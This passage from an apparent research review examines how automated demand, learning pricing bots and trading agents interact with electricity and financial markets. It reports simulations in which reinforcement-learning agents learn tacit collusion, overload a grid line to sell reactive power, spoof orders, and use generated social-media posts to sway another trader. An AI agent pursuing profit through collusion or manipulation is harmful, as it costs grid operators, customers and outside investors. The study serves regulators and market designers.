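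A stricter rule would make firms that are short pay the market price or the imbalance price, whichever is higher, so nobody could gain by being short. But a retailer would also pay the higher price when its error cancelled another firm's, and large firms, whose errors partly cancel within the company, would have an advantage over small ones. Regulators can instead prohibit deliberate imbalance and investigate suspicious cases, but they must then distinguish deliberate imbalances from forecasting errors.

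### When price and demand drive each other

Firms using either strategy know they are exploiting a rule, but automatic demand can strain the grid even if every owner only wants to use power when it is cheap, as the market encourages.

Suppose the price for each five-minute interval depends on the load in the previous one, and every extra megawatt raises it by €0.02 per MWh. Household devices together cut their use by 40 MW for each euro the price rises. If load is 100 MW above normal in one interval, the next price is €2 above normal, and the devices cut load to 80 MW below normal. The price then falls to €1.60 below normal, and load rises to 64 MW above. Each deviation is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 times the previous one, with the opposite sign, so the disturbance dies out. If the devices instead cut 60 MW per euro, the factor is 1.2 and the disturbance grows.

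| Interval | Deviation of load, 40 MW per euro | Deviation of load, 60 MW per euro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 MW | +100 MW |
| 1 | −80 MW | −120 MW |
| 2 | +64 MW | +144 MW |
| 3 | −51 MW | −173 MW |
| 10 | +11 MW | +619 MW |

The strain comes from the gap between the load the operator planned for and the actual load. In the case where the swings grow, the operator has planned supply in interval 10 for a load 516 MW below normal, but the actual load is 619 MW above normal. Reserves have to provide the difference of 1,135 MW. The swings stop growing only when the devices have nothing left to switch on or off.

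*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyzes the general case, in which supply and demand can be curved. The operator predicts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one and sets the price at the cost of supplying it. Consumers then choose how much to use. The system is stable if demand is less elastic than supply at every price, meaning that a 1% change in price always changes consumption by a smaller percentage than it changes production. The simple loop follows the same logic. At a slope of €0.02 per megawatt, a price increase of one euro adds 50 MW of supply, so the loop is stable when demand responds by 40 MW per euro and unstable when it responds by 60 MW.

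The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In one of their examples, demand is twice as elastic as supply at some prices, but the system stays stable because part of the demand is fixed.

A stable system can still be volatile. Roozbehani and colleagues show that the upper limit on its fluctuations grows in proportion to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the highest ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity. This term is 5 when θ is 0.8 and 20 when θ is 0.95. They also simulated a day of five-minute prices with an average demand of 4,000 MW. With almost all demand responding to the price, volatility was 51 times as high as in the same market without real-time pricing. In another simulation, which kept 70% of the usual demand fixed and used a gentler cost curve, volatility was 2.3 times as high. They chose the curves for illustration, so these figures don't predict how volatile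 a real grid would be.

The result depends mainly on the delay between load and price and on the operator not knowing how consumers will react. The model leaves out real difficulties by assuming that lines never reach capacity, plants have no maximum output, and reserves are unlimited and cost no more than ordinary power. It also leaves out some real protection, because many devices respond slowly or only within limits, which steadies the system. Roozbehani and colleagues expect little danger if only a small part of the population faces real-time prices.

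A better forecast helps only in some conditions. If the operator in the simple loop forecasts the next load as the average of the last two, the growing case settles down. In the simulations with curved supply and demand, forecasts of this kind calmed small disturbances at ratios of up to about 3, but could not stabilise the market after large ones once the ratio was above 1.05.

The most direct remedy is for consumers, or companies acting for them, to tell the operator in advance how much they will use at each price. The operator can then find the price at which supply and demand match, which removes the loop. But consumers would have to reveal their preferences for each interval, which they may hardly know themselves, and Roozbehani and colleagues expect this information to be costly to obtain. Limiting the number of customers on real-time prices is easier, but it gives up some of the savings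 from flexible demand. These savings matter most when wind and solar output is uncertain, and the model leaves out that uncertainty.

### How identical software acts as one large customer

The response of 40 or 60 MW per euro is the sum of many small responses. If each home's software cuts one kilowatt for every euro, 40,000 homes produce the stable case and 60,000 the unstable one. With the same software in every home, the limit for stability is 50,000 homes. Roozbehani and colleagues show formally that any number of identical consumers behaves like a single large one.

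Automatic responses strain the grid more when devices share a price threshold than when they respond gradually. If the 50,000 home batteries, which together draw 250 MW, all charge when the price is below €30, and the price without their load is €29, they all start at once. Their load raises the next price by €5 to €34, so they all stop, and the price returns to €29. Demand alternately rises and falls by 250 MW every five minutes, and the batteries charge only half the time.

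The next case uses the same batteries and total capacity, but spreads the thresholds evenly between €25 and €35. At €29, batteries with thresholds above the price start charging and draw 150 MW, which raises the price to €32. Some of them then stop, load falls to 75 MW, and the price drops to €30.50. After a few more intervals, the system settles at 100 MW and €31.

Firms have little reason to vary the settings on their own. A supplier sells the same program to everyone because a single version is cheaper to maintain, and each customer wants the threshold that saves the most money. Separate suppliers may also choose similar settings if they use the same price forecast. The common signal can be something other than a price, as the loss of data-centre load in Virginia showed.

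A rule could require devices to wait a random time before responding. In the unstable case with 60,000 homes, delaying half of them by one interval would stabilize the loop, because it would then behave as if the operator had averaged the last two loads. The owners of the delayed devices would save less, and the operator would get a slower response when it needed help quickly. The rule would therefore need an exception for devices that react to frequency rather than price.

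Variety among agents offers only limited protection. Darius and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios for a smart grid include herding by trading agents, but also chaotic markets that arise from agents of different kinds. In the battery example, the even spread of thresholds calmed the market, and two large groups with different settings could still have switched 125 MW at a time.

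## Simulations of pricing and bidding algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Patient firms can sustain a high price by threatening to retaliate, but the theory does not establish whether a program that only seeks profit would find such a strategy. Researchers study this by letting learning programs compete in a simulated market and examining what they learn. Most later work extends or disputes the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

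### How the programs learn

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards. After every period the program updates only the cell it has just used:

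new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

Here δ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, the weight on new experience. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old estimate is 5.00, the price earns 0.30, and the best estimate in the next situation is 5.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

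A situation consists of the two prices charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations, and the table has 3,375 cells. This short memory is enough for a program to respond to a price cut, because the cut moves it to a different row of the table.

If the program always chose the price that looked best, it might never discover a better one, so it sometimes picks a price at random. It does this with probability e^(−β*t*), where *t* is the number of periods so far. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β is 0.000004, so the program still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

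### The market and the profit-gain index

Two firms with a cost of 1 per unit sell similar but not identical products, so a price cut attracts some but not all of the rival's customers. If the firms compete in a single period, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223. If they maximise their joint profit, each charges about 1.93 and earns 0.338.

Calvano and colleagues place the observed profit on a scale between these two levels:

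Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

This profit-gain index is 0% under competition and 100% at full monopoly profit. At 85%, each firm earns about 0.32 per period. Both firms charge more than their cost even when they compete, so the competitive benchmark already includes the market power each firm has on its own.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and rate of experimentation, and stopped a session once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. Across 10,000 combinations, the average index ranged from 70% to 90%. They then varied the market for one combination:

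| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand rises and falls at random (larger swings) | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| A firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

The programs priced almost competitively when collusion was impossible or irrational. Without memory, they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the index dropped to 16%. Up to 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest one available. Both results suggest that memory and concern for later profit contributed to the high prices.

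### The forced price cut

High prices alone could mean that the programs had not found a profitable price cut. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period after learning had finished, then let both follow their learned strategies again.

The other program usually retaliated. Starting from a shared price of 1.78, for example, it cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, and in most sessions both prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

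After a small initial price cut, both programs went below the cut price before their prices recovered. This was the most telling result because punishment would look like this, while a system drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

Calvano and colleagues also checked whether each program's strategy was the best reply to its rival's. In about half the sessions, both programs played best replies along the path they followed, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. This check matters because a price war is not necessarily a punishment. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, forced price increases usually started price wars too.

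### Eight years of practice

The programs learned slowly, taking about 850,000 periods to settle for a typical combination of settings. That is eight years in a market that sets a price every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before then, but only gradually.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that the delay makes the collusion irrelevant to the firms. At a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1% of the total the programs are supposed to maximise. In those 165 periods the programs choose almost every price at random. They still earn high profits, but only because the researchers let them choose mostly among prices between the competitive and monopoly levels. Random choice from that list earns each firm 0.280 per period, already about 50% on the profit-gain index. With a list centred on the competitive price, random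 choice earns 0.172, which is less than the competitive profit.

The criticism of the price list applies more to early profits than to final profits. When Calvano and colleagues extended their list down to just below cost, the final profit gain fell but stayed above 60%.

Under the discounting argument, firms are indifferent to profits more than 165 periods away. At five-minute intervals, that is less than 14 hours, and real firms care about what they earn tomorrow. A realistic discount factor would be extremely close to 1, but Q-learning works badly with such values. Den Boer and colleagues found that the profit gain declined as the discount factor approached 1, although it remained between 70% and 90%. In a simpler version with only two prices, collusive equilibria disappeared.

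A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulator before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested a version of this by separating trained pairs and matching each program with one it had not trained against. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, since each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Prior training therefore speeds up learning, but a program trained against copies of itself will not necessarily collude with a competitor's program immediately.

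### High prices by mistake

Den Boer and colleagues used the two-price version to see exactly what the programs had learned. If both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.338, and if both charge the competitive price, each earns 0.223. A firm that undercuts alone earns 0.368 and leaves its rival 0.118. With a memory of one period, each firm has 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could examine all 256 pairs. Only three kinds of equilibrium exist:

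- Both firms always charge the low price.
- Both follow Friedman's rule and never return to the high price after a cut.
- Each charges the high price if both charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. A price cut is thus followed by one period of low prices and a return to the high one.

The second and third kinds can count as collusion, but they are not equilibria while the programs experiment a great deal, because a threat has little effect on a rival that chooses at random. The third kind appears only once the rate of experimentation falls below 29%, which took 12,308 periods in these simulations. Even then, both programs had to choose the high price by chance at the same moment, several times, before both estimated that it was profitable.

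In 1,000 simulations, about 43% of the pairs of programs ended in one of the two collusive equilibria and 4% in the competitive one. The other 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Both firms charged the high price about three quarters of the time, so a substantial part of the high prices came from pairs in which at least one program could have earned more with a different strategy.

Den Boer and colleagues also showed that forcing a firm to cut its price can be a misleading test for collusion. In their example, firm 2 punishes a cut by firm 1, and both then return to the high price, so the cut is unprofitable for firm 1. This looks like collusion, but firm 1 never punishes a cut by firm 2, which could therefore undercut whenever it liked. A researcher would miss this by forcing only firm 1 to cut its price, but would find it by testing each firm in turn.

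A pricing program can settle on a high price by mistake. A low price may have earned little early on, perhaps because the rival happened to charge even less. If the program then stops experimenting, it never tries the low price again and never corrects its estimate of what that price earns. It does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps choosing those prices and earning less than it estimated.

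In their paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) trace apparent collusion to imperfect exploration of this kind. They simulated a market in which programs buy and sell electricity for a few battery operators, instructed only to maximise profit. The programs used only past market prices and their own earnings to make decisions, and quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin suggest that a regulator could prevent this by requiring each program to learn separately or by intervening while the programs learn.

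Poor exploration can't fully explain the high prices, though. In Calvano and colleagues' three-firm market, more experimentation raised the profit gain from 64% to about 75%, and the programs played best replies more often. More experimentation also increased collusion in den Boer and colleagues' own two-price simulations, where 1% of pairs reached a collusive equilibrium when experimentation faded quickly and 55% did when it faded ten thousand times more slowly. More experimentation may therefore remove high prices that result from mistakes while making those sustained by retaliation more common.

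### Do better algorithms compete harder?

If many of the high prices come from algorithms' mistakes, a better algorithm should undercut them. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov simulated this in *Collusion by mistake* and found that certain more sophisticated algorithms exploit the ones that seem to collude. They conclude that progress in algorithms may in some situations solve the problem instead of making it worse.

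How a program learns can matter as much as how sophisticated it is. Den Boer and colleagues cite simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which programs worked out after each period what every other price would have earned, and updated their estimates for those prices too. Prices then became competitive. This method prevents the mistake described above because the program no longer has to try a low price to learn that it would have been profitable. A firm needs a reasonable model of its customers to use this method.

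The rules of the market also matter. In the simulations in Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), two sellers took turns changing their prices instead of changing them at the same time. When the programs had few possible prices to choose from, they reached collusive equilibria. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly moved through cycles in which the price rose and fell but stayed above the competitive level on average.

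*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of algorithms. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. The paper tests two such methods, deep Q-networks, which still estimate the value of each action, and proximal policy optimization, which directly adjusts how the program chooses, in small steps.

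Deng and colleagues let pairs of programs compete in three markets: one where the cheaper seller wins every customer, one where each seller also has limited capacity, and one like Calvano and colleagues' market. Q-learning with a table tended to produce the highest prices. The two deep-learning methods generally produced prices closer to competitive levels, and closer still when one method competed against the other. They also quickly earned more than table-based opponents that had already been trained.

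This undermines the common argument that if simple programs can collude, advanced ones will do so more easily, but it doesn't show that advanced programs collude less easily. Deng and colleagues call any price above the competitive one collusive, so their comparison shows how high prices are, not why. They also tested only particular methods in particular markets, and a different deep-learning method has produced signs of collusion on a simulated power grid.

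### Learning generators on a seven-bus grid

Simulations of electricity auctions have mostly used learning programs to approximate how generators would bid in equilibrium. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) counts only a handful that looked for collusion. Liang and colleagues (2020) studied how the discount factor changes the outcome when generators learn by deep reinforcement learning. Another study called an outcome collusive if every firm earned more than in any equilibrium of the single auction. This standard is demanding, but applying it requires calculating all the equilibria, which is feasible only in a very simple market.

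Seredyński and Tsaousoglou instead test how the programs behave. Their grid has seven buses (points where plants and customers connect to the network), each with its own price. Four generators with capacities between 35 and 42 MW serve a total demand of 66, 85 or 96 MW. Any three could meet even the highest demand if the lines had unlimited capacity, but line limits can make a local generator hard to replace.

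Each generator's offer starts at its true running cost and rises with output, and its program sets only the slope. For a plant with a running cost of €20 per MWh and a slope of 60, the offer is about €50 at half output. The slope can be as high as 4,000, in line with a price cap of €4,000. After each auction, the program receives its own generator's output and profit and the price at every bus, but not the other generators' offers.

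The researchers trained the programs in 18 settings, which combine three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in running costs, and a network with or without line limits. Each training run lasted 100,000 auctions, which would take nearly a year if held every five minutes. The learning method, called TD3, uses one neural network to choose the offer and others, called critics, to evaluate it during training.

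Prices were usually only modestly above the benchmark without line limits but much higher with them, especially when demand was high and running costs were similar. But this benchmark, like the $40 one in the three-plant auction, assumes offers at cost, so a price above it may reflect only market power.

### Three criteria for collusion

To separate the two explanations, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three of the 18 settings and tested each against three criteria.

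1. **Punishment of deviation.** After training, one generator switches to whatever offer earns it the most in the next auction, given the others' latest offers. The setting meets the criterion if the others lower their offers, the deviating generator loses profit, and everyone later returns to the old offers.
2. **Loss of punishment without memory or foresight.** The researchers train the programs again with very little memory and almost no weight on later profit. If retaliation kept prices high, this should weaken it.
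3. **Deviations that pay only briefly.** Starting from the learned offers, the generators take turns choosing their most profitable offer. The criterion is met if the first to deviate gains initially but ends up with less than before, once the others have responded.

All three settings have line limits:

| Setting | Punishment | Punishment after retraining | Deviation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
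| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals respond | Disappears | Pays only briefly | Fits collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals respond | Disappears | Pays only briefly | Fits collusion |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear response | Still none | No such pattern | Market power |

In the second setting, one generator hardly reacted to the deviation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that it left the cost of punishment to the other two, which could punish effectively without its help. In the third, the deviating generator kept its gain. Prices there were also above the benchmark, but the other generators weren't enforcing them, so the high prices more likely came from market power created by full transmission lines than from collusion.

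The contrast between the settings is the most valuable part of the study, because price levels alone could not have revealed it. The case for collusion in the first two settings is weaker than the table suggests. When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou introduced the second criterion, they expected retraining without memory or foresight to lower prices and profits, but it did not do so consistently, and some offers stayed about as high as before. They counted the criterion as met because the punishment had disappeared. But a program that can hardly remember the last auctions has little basis for punishing anyone, so the punishment was almost certain to disappear. Offers often stayed high without it, which suggests that market power accounts for a good part of the price in these two settings as well, as the researchers acknowledge.

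The third criterion doesn't separate collusion from poor learning. If programs bid too high by mistake, the first to correct the mistake would also gain, and all of them would earn less once the others followed.

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the first criterion. The researchers forced only one generator to deviate in each setting, so they can't rule out the problem in den Boer and colleagues' example, where only one of the two firms punishes. Forcing a generator to raise its offer would also have been a useful comparison. If its rivals had lowered their offers then too, their response to the original deviation would look less like punishment.

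### What the design leaves out

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three suspicious-looking settings out of 18 to test. They required offers that were stable enough to disturb, programs that did not simply bid the maximum, and at least one generator that could gain by deviating. This is a sensible way to look for an example of collusion, but because the settings were selected this way, finding signs of collusion in two of the three doesn't show how common it is. At least two of the 18 settings show signs of it, and nobody tested the other 15.

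Demand, running costs and line limits stayed fixed within each setting, so the price moved only when a bidder's offer changed, which made deviations easy to notice. On a real grid, the price can also fall because the wind picks up, and a program that punished every fall would start needless price wars. Random demand reduced but did not eliminate the profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. However, their programs had direct access to each other's prices, whereas a generator has to infer its rivals' offers from the market price.

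The critics also had access to information about all four generators during training. The programs that made the offers could not communicate and used only their own history, but they had learned from the critics' judgments. Competing firms would not normally share such data, but a common software supplier might. The simulation is therefore a better model of four customers of one supplier than of four independent firms. The study doesn't show whether the same pattern would emerge if each program learned separately, as Abada and Lambin recommend.

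In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations, each program chooses only a slope. They argue that this simplification works against collusion, because it gives a program fewer ways to collude than a real generator, which can price each part of its output. The programs do have fewer strategies, but a smaller choice can also make it easier for them to find a common one. Klein's sellers reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from, and the profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' simulations fell from 85% to 70% when they raised the number of prices from 15 to 100. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe their own results as an alarm bell and not as conclusive.

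### Learning traders and the accuracy of prices

The long training matters less in financial markets, where millions of interactions can take place within days. Calvano and colleagues warn that their model does not apply directly to these markets because traders usually have less market power than sellers of goods, although even a small effect on prices could be worth a lot of money. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) study trading programs that use reinforcement learning, unlike older trading algorithms, which follow fixed rules written by people.

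Such traders could earn more by holding back. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and that every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,330 shares, the price rises to $106.67, and each earns about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises only to $105 and each earns $12,500. But one of them could then earn about $14,100 by buying 3,750 while the other still bought 2,500, so their restraint needs an explanation, just as a high price does.

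One possible mechanism is retaliation. If the price rises further than it should, each program responds as if the other had bought too much and trades heavily for a while, which costs both of them money. The other is a shared mistake. A program tries a large order on a day when unrelated buyers push the price above $110, and it takes a large loss. It then avoids large orders, even though they are usually profitable, and so never corrects the mistake. If both programs learn in this way, both trade too little and profit from it.

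Random trading by other people would make retaliation harder, because it hides who bought too much, but it would make the mistake more common, because it causes more misleading losses. If a regulator made the market noisier to break up collusion, profits could therefore stay the same, with the mistake sustaining them instead of retaliation.

Either way, the market price becomes less accurate. In the example, it ends $5 below the true value instead of $3.33 below. This also harms people who didn't sell to the two traders, because investors and companies use share prices to decide where to put money.

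### From possibility to frequency

One sound example is enough to prove that something is possible, so the simulations have shown that independent programs can collude, an idea some people had dismissed as science fiction. Simulations are also useful for finding out how the collusion works, because researchers can erase a program's memory, force it to cut its price and run the same market a thousand times, which they can't do with a real business such as a petrol station. Regulators could run some of the same tests on a firm's actual software.

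Simulations cannot show how often algorithms learn to keep prices high in real markets. The researchers choose the algorithm, the list of prices, the length of training and the rivals, and changing one of these can turn a collusive market into a competitive one. The simulated firms also use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. In the 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues argue that this synchronisation suggests real firms would need an explicit agreement to reproduce the result. They see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing software, unless firms use it to carry out a cartel or write it with the intent to collude.

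That conclusion is probably too reassuring for firms that buy from the same supplier, because they could have the same program and settings without agreeing on anything. It is more convincing for firms that develop their own software. Determining which case applies to plants B and C would require knowing who supplied their programs, how those programs were trained and how often the owners override them, and firms rarely disclose any of this.

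## Simulations of agents that exploit rules or manipulate prices

A single agent can profit from exploiting a rule or manipulating a price, whereas a program that learns to keep prices high needs rivals that do the same. Researchers study exploitation and manipulation by rewarding a learning agent for profit, giving it a set of actions, and checking whether the strategy it learns harms anyone. How much the experiment proves depends heavily on which actions the agent is given. If it learns to manipulate prices using only ordinary orders, a firm could deploy a similar program without suspecting that it would do so. But if the designers gave the agent a special way to mislead others, the experiment mainly shows that using it is profitable.

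### Causing a voltage problem and selling the remedy

*ANALYSE* (2023), by Wolgast, Wenninghoff and colleagues, presents software in which learning agents search a simulated grid, its communications and its market for weaknesses. Three of these researchers had tried the idea in 2021 on a market for reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Grid operators use reactive power to control voltage and have to get it from nearby sources.

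The three researchers simulated a rural network with 97 buses. One owner controlled nine loads and nine generators near the end of one line. These made up about 12% of the network's load capacity and 4% of its generating capacity. The loads worked roughly like water heaters with a tank. They could draw power earlier or later but used the same total amount. Every 15 minutes, the agent set each load anywhere between zero and full power. It did not control the generators, which always offered reactive power on the same terms. Its reward was the generators' profit from selling reactive power, minus a penalty for load settings that the storage did not allow.

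The operator bought the cheapest reactive power that kept voltages within 5% of their target and lines at or below 60% of their capacity. The agent learned to run its loads at full power together, which lowered the local voltage and filled the line. The operator then had to buy reactive power, but the full line kept it from getting enough from generators further away, so it needed the owner's generators. Afterwards the agent turned the loads down until they had room to run at full power together again.

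The researchers trained 15 agents separately and tested them on twelve weeks of data that the agents had not seen:

| | Loads follow their normal pattern | Average of the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's profit (normal = 100) | 100 | 423 |
| Cases of an overloaded line | 3 | 2,216 |
| Cases of voltage below the limit | 0 | 3,103 |
| Cases of voltage above the limit | 0 | 2 |

The operator, and ultimately its customers, paid for most of this. Competing generators lost market share as the owner's share grew by about 40%. The low voltage also affected other customers on the line.

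The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumptions. Payment rose with the square of the reactive power sold, so a generator that sold twice as much made four times the profit. The researchers also tripled every load in the network, which they call quite unrealistic, to make sure the agent could cause violations. The simulated operator had no voltage-control equipment of its own. The same strategy might earn nothing on a stronger network.

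Nobody programmed the strategy, but the design left the agent few alternatives. It controlled only loads and earned money only from reactive power, so it could raise its reward only by using the loads to affect those sales. *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge* (2020), a research plan the researchers had helped to write, had already described households that synchronise their demand to push the voltage out of range and then share the profit with generators. The agents worked out the timing, and their results showed that an owner who sees only its own small part of the network can make the strategy work.

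### Redispatch, batteries and constructed scenarios

The strategy resembles redispatch gaming, in which a plant makes congestion worse and is then paid to relieve it. To test for this directly, researchers could let an agent choose its offers in a national auction followed by a redispatch market, and check whether it starts selling power that the line cannot carry. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, so the case that software would learn redispatch gaming rests on theory and on the analogy with reactive power. That analogy has a weakness, because markets for reactive power are themselves still largely a subject of research.

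Evidence on batteries is also thin. *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (2024) argues that full transmission lines can give a single battery considerable market power in its region, and that its strategic bids distort both day-ahead planning and real-time balancing. *Storage-Based Strategic Manipulation of Constraint-Binding Patterns in Power Networks* (2026) addresses storage that manipulates which grid limits take effect. Neither shows that a bidding program that learns from profit would learn to worsen congestion. Such a result would also be harder to interpret for a battery than for a gas plant. If a program offers a battery's energy at $150 when the market price is $60, it may be withholding the energy to raise the price, or saving it for an evening when the forecast price is $200. Fuel cost can't be used to tell these apart, because the real cost of discharging now is the later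 sale the battery gives up.

Darius and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, smart-grid scenarios that they constructed from recent research to identify risks. The scenarios include herding, chaotic prices, tacit collusion, and agents that develop their own way of communicating. The researchers did not measure any of these patterns on a grid, so an operator cannot use the scenarios to estimate how likely a pattern is or how much damage it would do. The scenarios are most useful as a list of patterns to simulate.

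### Manipulation with ordinary orders

Experiments with simulated financial markets are more varied. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) offers the clearest example, because its agent can only buy and sell. The agent trades one asset over 21 steps and must start and finish with no holdings. Its reward is the cash left at the end. It cannot profit from a lucky long-term investment, so any systematic gain has to come from the way its own orders move the price.

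A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose that every order moves the price by one cent, regardless of its size, and that the trader also gets a worse price per share on larger orders, by half a cent times the number of shares in the order. Starting at $100, the trader buys one share in each of twelve steps, then sells four in each of three steps. The purchases push the price up by twelve cents, and the sales push it down by only three. The trader pays $1,200.72, receives $1,201.08 and makes 36 cents. If each order instead moved the price by one cent per share, the sales would undo the whole rise and the trader would make no profit.

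Real markets have some of this property, since studies of individual trades usually find that a large order moves the price less than in proportion to its size. Tsaknaki and colleagues modeled a market in which an order of size *v* permanently moves the price by θ*v*^δ. They set δ to 0.1, so an order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. They proved that profitable manipulation was possible in the model, then compared two ways of finding it from the same amount of simulated data. One method used the correct equations and estimated their coefficients, while the other trained a reinforcement-learning agent without any information about how prices formed.

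The outcome depended on volatility, the random movement of the price. When volatility was low, the equation-based method did better because it could estimate the coefficients almost perfectly. At intermediate volatility, the learning agent found profitable manipulations and did better than the other method, even with fairly little training data. When volatility was high, neither method found any, because noise hid the effect of the agent's own orders.

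This is good evidence that an agent can discover manipulation without being given a special means of doing it, but the market in the model is a formula, with no other traders who could lose money, become suspicious or stop responding to the purchases. In a real market, whoever bought the shares at the inflated price would lose money and have some reason to learn from it.

Other experiments do include traders who react. David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) studies spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to create a false impression of demand or supply. When other traders watched the list of open orders, a sufficiently capable agent could learn spoofing as its most profitable strategy without anyone intending it. Tsaknaki and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-performing strategies, discovered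 a pump-and-dump pattern. It bought, let trend-following traders push the price up further, and then sold.

### Agents given a motive or a lever

According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gave its agent spoofing and pinging (sending small orders to detect large hidden ones) as ready-made actions, alongside honest ones. All the agent could learn was when manipulation was profitable, given trading costs, penalties and how easily the market absorbed orders. The study therefore doesn't test whether software would invent spoofing, but it could help a regulator decide how large a penalty has to be to deter manipulation.

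An agent can also take ordinary actions for an unusual motive. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market whose trades determine a benchmark, a published figure that other contracts use to calculate payments. One trader held such contracts, and the others had no stake in the benchmark. That trader manipulated the benchmark using either simple fixed rules or a strategy learned by deep reinforcement learning. It earned less from its trades but significantly more from the contracts tied to the benchmark.

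Suppose a trading agent holds contracts that pay $10,000 for every dollar on the benchmark. It overpays for shares, loses $3,000 on them and raises the benchmark by 50 cents, which brings in $5,000. If the distorted trades cost all traders together $500, the traders as a group are still $4,500 better off. But the party on the other side of the contracts, which may never have traded in this market, has lost $5,000. Shearer and Rauterberg found that traders' total gains rose in the same way, even though the gains from trade itself fell and, under natural assumptions, outsiders with the opposite position lost. A supervisor who looked only at traders inside the market would have missed the outsiders' losses.

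This harm came mainly from the manipulator's motive and did not require learning. Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, had already found the same pattern when every trader, including the manipulator, followed simple rules.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent direct control over the tone of social-media posts. His simulated exchange replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to trade and picked a "sentiment" number between −1 and 1. The program turned that number into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them to a small language model, which wrote a matching post. Each minute, a second trader read a sample of posts, most of them generated from the real orders, and traded in the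 direction of the prevailing sentiment. The agent was rewarded for the percentage change in its portfolio's value and had no information about what the sentiment number meant.

The agent earned an average of $803 a day across the nine securities with posting, about 50% more than the $533 it earned with posting switched off. It earned more with posting on seven of the nine. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader for its own benefit.

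The evidence for this is weaker than the headline gain suggests. The other trader's average loss grew only from about $17 to $20 a day, far too little to explain the agent's extra $270. Most of that money presumably came from the replayed orders, whose owners could not react. Results also varied widely between trials. A rough calculation from the reported spread, treating the trials as independent, gives a standard error of about $200 for the difference, so chance could explain a gain of this size. Comparing the same days with and without posts would give a more precise answer.

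Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data used to train the agent. In a separate test without the other trader, the agent's average profit was over $500 on that hour and about $20 on a later half hour of the same day. The experiment makes it plausible that software controlling both trades and text could pump and dump by accident, but it doesn't show how much such software would earn in a market it wasn't trained on.

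### Testing a rule before adopting it

Market designers can also use agents that look for loopholes to test a proposed rule. They can simulate the grid under the rule, reward an agent for profit and see what it does. If the agent finds a harmful strategy, the designers change the rule and retrain the agent, because otherwise it would only try strategies it had learned under the old rule. The 2020 research plan proposed comparing market designs this way to learn which rules resist which strategies and which rules make attacks easiest to detect.

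The designer also has to decide what counts as harm, since a new way to earn money may be welcome. In the reactive-power experiment, the researchers counted a strategy as harmful if it raised the owner's expected profit, damaged the grid's health and was repeatable. They could measure the damage because they knew how the loads would have behaved without the agent. A real battery or factory may have no such baseline.

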